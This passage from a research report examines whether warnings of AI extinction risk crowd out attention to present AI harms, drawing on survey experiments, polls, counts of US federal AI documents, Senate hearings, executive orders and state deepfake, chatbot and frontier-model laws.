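Norway is a partial exception. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,998 people and found that worry about climate change fell slightly between January 2020 and January 2021. Among the 2,065 people asked about infection, the fall was no larger for those who feared it more, as it should have been if the pandemic had used up their worry. People who worried more about infection were also slightly more worried about climate change. In Germany, *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found that concern about the climate did not fall and may have risen for a time.

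None of these studies can show what would have happened without the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues note that youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires also took place between their surveys and could have offset a loss of concern. Some evidence also points the other way. *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a research review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), cites studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions. It also describes a survey experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about climate alone.

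The fall in attention matters more to the distraction claim than the fact that worry stayed stable, because someone can remain worried about deepfakes and still stop reading about them or writing to legislators. Studies that measure only worry could therefore miss the distraction critics complain about.

### Share and level

Critics and their opponents can also draw opposite conclusions from the same record because one side looks at an issue's share of attention and the other at the amount it gets. In a made-up example, a legislature increases its hearings on AI risk from 40 to 60 a year, while the share about present harms falls from 75 to 60 percent. The number of hearings about present harms still rises, from 30 to 36.

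| Subject of hearing | First year | Second year, total grows | Second year, total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 30 (75%) | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Catastrophic risk | 10 (25%) | 24 (40%) | 16 (40%) |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the total grows to 60 hearings, present harms get 36, six more than in the first year. At their old share they would have had 45, an increase of 15, so the lower share removes nine of those 15 additional hearings, or 60 percent. If the total stays at 40, the lower share means six fewer hearings on present harms than in the first year.

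The number of British tweets about climate probably fell along with their share. The figures give only shares, which could have fallen because people tweeted more during the pandemic, but the total would have had to more than double for the number of climate tweets to hold steady.

A fall in present harms' share of AI hearings doesn't prove that catastrophic risk crowded them out, since the extra hearings on catastrophe may have replaced hearings on something other than AI. Crowding out is also possible when the number of hearings on present harms rises.

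Which column of the table is more realistic depends on the arena. A committee has a limited number of hearing days and perhaps two or three staff members who understand AI. It can take time from other subjects, but the same staff will probably have to prepare for both kinds of AI hearing. News organizations are more flexible because a website can always publish another article, although front-page space and reporters' time remain limited. Zhu doubted that more news outlets would enlarge the audience's agenda, because people would still have only 24 hours in a day. Judging by the pandemic studies, people's capacity for worry is the most flexible.

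Unfortunately, researchers have the best evidence about worry, where distraction is least likely, and much less about committees, where it is most likely.

### Whether AI worries reinforce each other

Two issues are *complements* if attention to one raises attention to the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes extinction by AI very seriously, argues that worries about AI are usually complements. Hearing about a new AI danger, he says, doesn't normally make the others seem less frightening. He also thinks most measures against one kind of danger are harmless or helpful for the other.

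He allows for exceptions. Anyone with a limited budget for reducing harm has to choose, and some quick fixes for today's systems would not work on more capable ones. In politics, opponents who hear five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the rest.

Mowshowitz also complains that campaigns about AI ethics have made "safety" a toxic word among some officials in Washington, which makes it harder to interest them in extinction risk. If so, campaigns about one AI issue have hurt another by damaging its reputation, without drawing attention away from it. This doesn't contradict his point about what individuals fear, but it makes the argument less reassuring about politics.

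Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He separates the feared effect on individual opinions from the feared effect on the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks events have borne out neither. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, after which he saw the safety and ethics groups benefit from each other's work even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

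Because present harms and catastrophic risks both concern AI, attention to one can help or hurt the other. A story about a rogue agent can remind readers of a biased one, and a single bill can cover both risks. But the two often depend on the same reporters, staff and committees, which a war and a budget deficit mostly don't.

### How to detect crowding out

To find out whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms, researchers would need something that changed the amount of such talk without otherwise affecting interest in present harms. Coxon's resignation is hard to use for this because it came on the same day that OpenAI presented its solution to the fluid flow problem, and either event could explain a later change in coverage of bias or jobs.

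In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg compared natural disasters that happened when the news was otherwise quiet with disasters that coincided with events such as the Olympic Games. Disasters that competed with the Olympics for coverage got less of it and were less likely to receive American aid. Because the Olympics have nothing to do with how much help victims need, this is good evidence that competition for news space can change what a government does.

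Researchers could adapt the method to AI by comparing prominent extinction warnings issued on quiet news days with similar warnings that a hurricane or an election pushed off the front page. They would count stories, hearings and bills on present harms over the following months, once the competing event had left the news. If the distraction claim is right, those counts should be lower after the warnings that got more coverage. The researchers would have to measure both the number of items on present harms and their share of the total, and include subjects other than AI to see which ones lost attention. There may be too few prominent warnings so far for a precise answer.

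No one seems to have applied a design like this to AI in newsrooms or legislatures. Grunewald's model of Google searches had no comparable source of accidental variation. Researchers can assign headlines at random in survey experiments, which solves the problem for individual opinions, but these experiments can't show how a committee chair would otherwise have used the time spent on a hearing about extinction.

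## Survey experiments and polls on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) is the best test so far of whether warnings of extinction change individual opinions. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned 10,800 people to read different headlines about AI, or none, and then asked them to rate its dangers.

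### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between treatment groups.

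Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. For *capability*, they rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized after Study 1 that this question might mix up two things, so they added separate questions about *likelihood* (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it happened).

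The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
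| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were also increases, although only the one in Study 1 was clearly significant after adjustment. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

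The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses. A *P value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05, which means that about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will produce a false positive. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting the P values upward makes false positives less likely.

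The awkward result is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risks thought present harms would matter less if they happened. After adjustment, P was 0.051, which is too close to the 0.05 cutoff to dismiss the result on that basis. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, which had more participants, found a small increase. Judging by its P value, the margin of error in Study 3 ran from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

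Study 3 differed from Study 2 in two ways, either of which might have affected the result. It had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement about present harms, whereas Study 2 gave each person one statement chosen at random.

In Study 3, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. People probably do think extinction would be worse than misinformation or job loss, so they may have given high scores to anything that sounded serious. If so, the impact ratings are a poor measure of how much harm people expect.

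### How far the result reaches

Some readers have treated the experiments as conclusive. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz wrote that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The results support her statement better than they support the paper's title.

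One limitation is that the survey itself drew attention to present harms. Someone who has just read five headlines about extinction may still give misinformation a high score when a researcher asks about it, but might not have thought of it otherwise. The experiments measured worry rather than attention, while in the pandemic studies mainly attention fell.

Participants also read the headlines only once and answered soon afterward. Months of front-page stories could have a larger effect, partly by replacing stories on other subjects. The ratings also don't measure how people vote or how governments allocate funding. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to political action, but their article focuses on the ratings.

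The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the sample representative of the public. Opt-in samples can be badly wrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when the Pew Research Center asked people it had recruited at random. The finding that headlines about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern is therefore more reliable than the finding that present harms worry people more.

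No other team appears to have published a replication, and opinion has changed since 2024. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56 to 70 percent in the eleven months to March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This is roughly what Merchant would predict and Mollick would not, but new AI products and layoffs could have increased concern about jobs even if warnings of extinction had no effect.

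General unease about AI has changed much less. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The June figure predates both the investigators' description of the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings.

A related experiment suggests that short texts may be too weak to change some opinions about AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey that told participants AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on their group. Participants given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed. If people's views on job loss are that hard to change, five headlines about extinction might not reduce their concern, even if a year of news coverage would.

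### Message tests and a talk at Harvard

Even if warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, they may be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling, considering whether they would sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

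Trippenbach and colleagues, who come from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand stronger regulation. They hope that people who mobilize out of concern for jobs and children will win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, and they were not trying to play down extinction. As campaigners, they have a stake in the strategy they recommend.

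Three messages are also very few for judging a theme. The mental health theme got a poor average largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Clumsy wording could have hurt the existential theme in the same way. The method also ranks messages only against one another, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive.

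Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate success, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. These weapons are also a catastrophic risk, so the test doesn't show that people ignore catastrophe in general. People may respond better to a danger they can picture.

Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August to test arguments about AI. One argument for safety rules worked with both conservatives and liberals. It started with present problems such as job loss and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to represent the public, and the result doesn't show how much each part of the argument contributed.

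Longer exposure to the argument that AI could cause human extinction does seem to change some minds. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

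The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. This overstates the change, because the average rose by only about six points and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

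The study had no control group, the speaker helped write it, and people who had just heard him may have felt pressure to agree. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The survey did not ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the talk made people care less about them.

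### How the question changes the answer

National polls are better evidence about what Americans think, but which danger ranks first depends heavily on how pollsters ask. When people rate each concern separately, they can call everything important. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). On this evidence, the public doesn't put either kind of danger first.

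Polls that make people choose between AI risks show which one concerns them more. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released 12 days later, asked which was the greater concern, only 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, while 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity. This doesn't show that most people would put present harms first, because someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen would also choose humans using AI.

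The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents could be somewhat concerned even if they thought this was unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that asked instead whether extinction was likely, and 27 percent said it was. The surveys took place months apart and covered somewhat different groups, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap.

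Jain's survey also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 percent named AI. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI. Jain concludes that they don't care, but some may think the government can't do anything about the risk, or may have more urgent problems such as rent. The result doesn't support prioritizing present harms either, because a voter worried about deepfakes or biased software could also have named AI.

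Poll results also depend on how the possible answers are divided. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job loss. If the pollsters had combined the first two, electricity would have had 53 percent. Splitting a category can also change which concern ranks first. Suppose 60 percent of people worry most about present harms and 40 percent about catastrophe. If a poll lists catastrophe as one answer and divides present harms evenly among four, each of the four gets 15 percent and catastrophe appears to be the public's greatest fear.

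Wording can affect experts' answers too. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts in their Delphi study for their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, because experts could choose a top concern from outside their own expertise.

Roser compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, despite differences in question wording. Offering a middle option mainly affected how many people took either side. In Pew's survey, which offered one, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good.

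Support for regulation is also broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that Americans choosing between hypothetical regulations for workplaces, policing and warfare preferred those that put safety ahead of innovation. A standard could require companies to test whether their systems discriminate, whether they help users make bioweapons, or both, so a legislator who wanted to start with either danger could claim public support.

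## Which risks appear in US bills, hearings and executive orders

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted the risks in 684 federal documents and found that rogue AI was one of the less common ones. If talk of extinction had taken over AI policy in Washington, rogue AI should appear in these documents far more often than fraud or discrimination.

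### A count of 684 documents

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They include bills, enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers whose last major step, such as introduction or passage, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document for its coverage of 24 risks. For each risk, a document got the lowest score for no mention, the middle score for a brief mention, and the highest for specific measures against it, usually set out in a paragraph or more.

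Hung and colleagues calculate two figures from the scores. *Breadth* is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. *Depth* is the share of those documents that got the highest score for that risk. Discrimination, for example, appears in 87 documents, so its breadth is about 13 percent. Of those documents, 37 set out specific measures, so its depth is about 43 percent.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
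|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Centralization of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |

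The category closest to rogue AI, "AI pursuing its own goals", appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination, and in only two more than inequality and job quality. This somewhat understates the interest in rogue AI, because the "dangerous capabilities" category also includes misaligned systems. Even if all 123 documents in that category were about rogue AI, rogue AI would still appear in fewer documents than fraud.

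The figures for labor and corporate power are low. Only one document in 684 has specific measures against the centralization of power, although Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered it one of the five most severe risks. The devaluation of human work and creativity appears in 16 documents, none of which has specific measures against it. People who worry about jobs or the power of AI companies therefore have good reason to say that Washington neglects these issues, but it has written little about rogue AI either. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid subjects like labor and corporate power because they raise disputes about values and who should get what.

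The most common risks are harder to classify as either present harms or catastrophic risks. Security flaws in AI systems appear in 332 documents, AI that doesn't work reliably in 261, and loss of privacy in 184. An unreliable system could be a hospital's diagnostic software or a missile's guidance system. Putting all of these documents in one category would determine which category looked larger.

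### How far to trust the count

The way AGORA counts documents overrepresents military subjects. It often enters each AI section of a long law as a separate document, so one defense act can add dozens of documents while a short bill on discrimination adds one. Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, whether it is a major executive order or a minor research program. So although national security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents and finance in 93, officials did not necessarily spend four times as much effort on national security.

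The count also combines bills that never passed with laws in force, so it is a better record of what officials wrote about than of what the law requires. It also leaves out most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. An employer that uses software to reject Black applicants may be breaking the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a swindler who clones someone's voice is still committing fraud. Legislators may write less about discrimination by AI partly because discrimination is already illegal. No comparable body of older law covers AI systems that pursue their own goals.

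Errors by the language model matter most for the rarest risks. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project, warns that the model tends to find risks that aren't there when a document uses governance language. If it wrongly found a given risk in 2 percent of the documents, the roughly 14 false mentions would hardly affect the count of 160 for fraud but would make up two-thirds of the 21 for centralization of power. The model had particular trouble with "governance failure", the second most common risk at 267 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier presentation of the results, advised against relying on that category's high ranking.

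The figures for fraud and for cyberattacks and weapons may also be swapped. An appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper gives each category the other's definition. This is an easy mistake to make, because the AI Incident Database and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* number the two categories in opposite orders. If only the appendix is wrong, the table above is correct, but if the model used the swapped definitions, weapons and cyberattacks have 160 documents and fraud has 112. Only a fifth of the "fraud" documents mention the finance industry, which seems low for fraud, although the category also includes sexual deepfakes. Either way, rogue AI, labor and concentration stay near the bottom.

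A more basic problem for the distraction claim is that these totals combine six years, so they can't show displacement, which is a change over time. The 87 documents on discrimination could mean 20 a year until 2023 and very few afterward, or the reverse. To look for displacement, researchers would have to compare the number of documents on discrimination before and after spring 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent. They would also have to compare whole two-year Congresses, because members introduce many more bills in the first year than in the second.

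### What Congress has passed

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so it does not mix bills with laws. Of these provisions, 111 come from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set policy and authorize spending for the military.

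Most of the provisions require nothing of AI companies. Congress typically ordered a study, funded research or training, or told officials to consult one another. One provision set up a pilot program to use AI in planning the aerial refueling of military aircraft. Another told the director of national intelligence to draft a policy on AI tools that people can use without writing code. The Emerging Technology Observatory points out that more provisions promote or study AI than address its dangers.

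Among the provisions that deal with danger, the most common concern is security, followed by reliability and safety. Much of this work is about making sure that military equipment works. Some of it relates to catastrophe, such as a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI, and some to present harms, such as research on detecting fabricated images and a study of online deception aimed at members of the armed forces and their families.

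The emphasis on defense reflects how Congress operates as much as what its members fear. Congress passes a defense act every year, so a senator's AI proposal is more likely to be enacted as a section of that act than as a separate bill. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened this way. Proposals on discrimination in hiring or lending usually don't fit into a defense act as easily as proposals on military software do.

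The latest act, from December 2025, continues the pattern. It creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, where senior Pentagon officials will develop AI policy, including how to evaluate AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, while the Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections. Since two counts of the same law can differ this much, small differences between the counts in the table may not be meaningful.

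### Six Senate hearings

Hearings show whom lawmakers listen to before they write bills. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She read about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped their statements into themes.

Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list is more mixed. She classifies eight of the 21 purely as industry, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and five more as having some past or present tie to it. Together they make up a majority of the witnesses, but the five include Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and a former OpenAI employee, who were unlikely to be speaking for the companies. Three other witnesses came from media companies or their trade associations. Nobody on the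 list represented a union or a civil rights organization.

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it so that American values prevail. Claims about the benefits could be extravagant. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also warns of catastrophe, estimated that AI matching human abilities would be worth $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that these ideas let senators treat current harms, such as scams against older people and pollution from data centers, as an acceptable tradeoff.

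In that claim, the distraction is the promise of future benefits. Fear of catastrophe did come up, though. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he didn't expect a pause and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Two of the six hearings were about harms already under way, one to journalism and the other from election deepfakes. Leach doesn't count how often each risk came up and has no earlier hearings for comparison, so her study can't show whether discussion of catastrophic risk took time from discussion of bias. It is also one researcher's reading of one subcommittee. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the first of these hearings in nearly opposite terms. R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, says senators and witnesses proposed new agencies, licenses and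 audits in an atmosphere of fear, while Leach sees industry persuading senators to do too little. Both descriptions have some truth, because the senators wouldn't consider stopping AI but were willing to consider licensing it.

### From Biden's order to the Accord

Presidents can change policy faster than Congress, and the White House's list of dangers has changed considerably since 2023. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), issued on October 30, named fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. It had separate sections on workers and on civil rights. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order defined those models partly by whether they could help someone make biological weapons or could evade human control.

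President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Days later, in January 2025, the White House issued a replacement that required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one. Its stated aim was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order covered ideological bias, meaning political slant in what AI systems produce. Unlike the old order, it did not cover unequal treatment of Black applicants or borrowers, or AI that evades human control.

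In 2026 the White House again took up the dangers of AI, this time as a cybersecurity problem. On June 2 Trump signed an order that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. It sets up a voluntary partnership in which the government, AI developers and companies that run critical infrastructure look for and fix software vulnerabilities. Officials must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

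The order rules out any mandatory license. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Competition was evidently still an argument against security rules as well as bias rules.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, goes further into how companies run themselves. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI that surpasses humans. To carry out the Accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external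 auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and will make it clearer which dangers the Accord covers in practice.

### Did competition and security push bias aside?

The orders suggest an alternative to the claim that warnings of extinction distracted policymakers from present harms. Officials in Washington may have paid less attention to bias because they became preoccupied with China and national security, and the warnings may have had little effect.

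The January 2025 order fits this explanation better than it fits the distraction claim. Trump revoked measures against both bias and catastrophe, but if fear of catastrophe had displaced concern about bias, the measures against catastrophe should have survived. People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination both lost influence. The administration also turned the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

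R Street sees the same change in Congress. It contrasts the Senate's May 2023 hearing on rules for AI with one in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", where Senator Ted Cruz and many other lawmakers made beating China a priority. Sam Altman, who testified at both, urged senators to regulate AI in 2023 but said in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

However, the two hearings are a poor before-and-after comparison. Different committees held them, and a Democrat chaired the first and a Republican the second. Cruz might have held much the same hearing in 2023 if he had been chair. R Street's author has also testified in Congress on AI policy and welcomes the change, so the account may overstate the contrast.

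The defense act for fiscal year 2023 has the largest share of the AI provisions in the Georgetown analysis, and Biden signed it in December 2022, months before the pause letter. Congress was therefore already concentrating on military AI before warnings of extinction became prominent, so those warnings can't have caused that focus. Ten months after signing the act, Biden issued an order on bias and workers, so a strong interest in security didn't prevent the White House from taking up discrimination.

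A simpler explanation for 2025 is that the presidency changed parties. Trump's administration opposed diversity programs throughout the government and would probably have dropped most of Biden's measures on bias even if China had no AI industry. Officials may have cited competition to justify changes that the election caused. It's impossible to tell from the orders alone, because the party in power and the emphasis on competition changed in the same month.

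Bills could show whether competition with China or the change of party in power drew attention away from bias, since members of both parties introduce them whoever is president. If competition with China did, Democrats should have introduced fewer bills on discrimination by AI after 2024, with the largest drop among those who took up the issue of China. If the change of party did, Democrats should have kept introducing such bills, but fewer of the bills should have advanced.

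Some of the attention may have moved from Washington to the states. R Street reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. That is more than all the federal documents Hung and colleagues found in six years. Colorado had already passed a law on algorithmic discrimination, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

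## Why deepfake and child-safety laws passed more easily than frontier-risk laws

States have passed far more laws on deepfakes and chatbots than on frontier models. This only partly supports the view that present harms are easy to legislate on and catastrophic risk is hard. Three large states now have frontier-risk laws, and Congress has left most of its child-safety bills unfinished. Broad laws against discrimination by AI, which is also a present harm, have done worse than either.

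### What the states have passed

Deepfake laws made up a little under half of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025, according to two counts by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 AI laws, of which 67 restrict deepfakes. An earlier report, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, counts 65 deepfake laws out of 136. The counts differ mainly because the earlier report stops at November 21, when seven states were still in session.

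*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Trackers disagree because they define "AI law" differently. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted another 109, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. If they enact as many in the rest of 2026 as they did in the second half of 2025, the total for the year will be 147. Illinois and California have both added important laws since July.

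Chatbots drew the most legislative activity in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and enacted 14. Republicans control the governorship and legislature in eight of the states that passed them, and Democrats control both in the other six. Most of the laws require a warning that the chatbot isn't human, as well as precautions against self-harm and against sexual content involving minors. California went further in September with a law that makes operators assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, which no other state requires, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

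Only California, New York and Illinois have comparable laws on frontier models. But counting laws overstates the difference, because each state has to define its own crimes and so may need its own deepfake law, while a single frontier-risk law in California covers most of the leading American developers.

Frontier bills also haven't failed unusually often. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted 210 state bills that could affect private companies. It put 2.9 percent under frontier models and 5.4 percent under AI safety, which makes 6 frontier bills, or 17 if the safety bills are included. Two became law, a success rate of between 12 and 33 percent. The rate was 12 percent for all AI bills in MultiState's 2025 count and about 11 percent for chatbot bills in 2026, based on the total of 126 bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).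 These rates come from different trackers, and two laws are too few for a reliable percentage. Still, the clearest difference is in how many legislators, in how many states, wanted to write each kind of bill.

### Six measures compared

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), Salazar (R) | House 409–2, Senate unanimous | Law, May 2025 |
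| GUARD Act (federal) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Senate committee 22–0 | Not law |
| SB 1047 (California) | Wiener (D) | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener (D) | Large majorities in both chambers | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Bores (D), Gounardes (D) | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | Law, December 2025 |
| S. 2938 (federal) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No floor vote | Not law |

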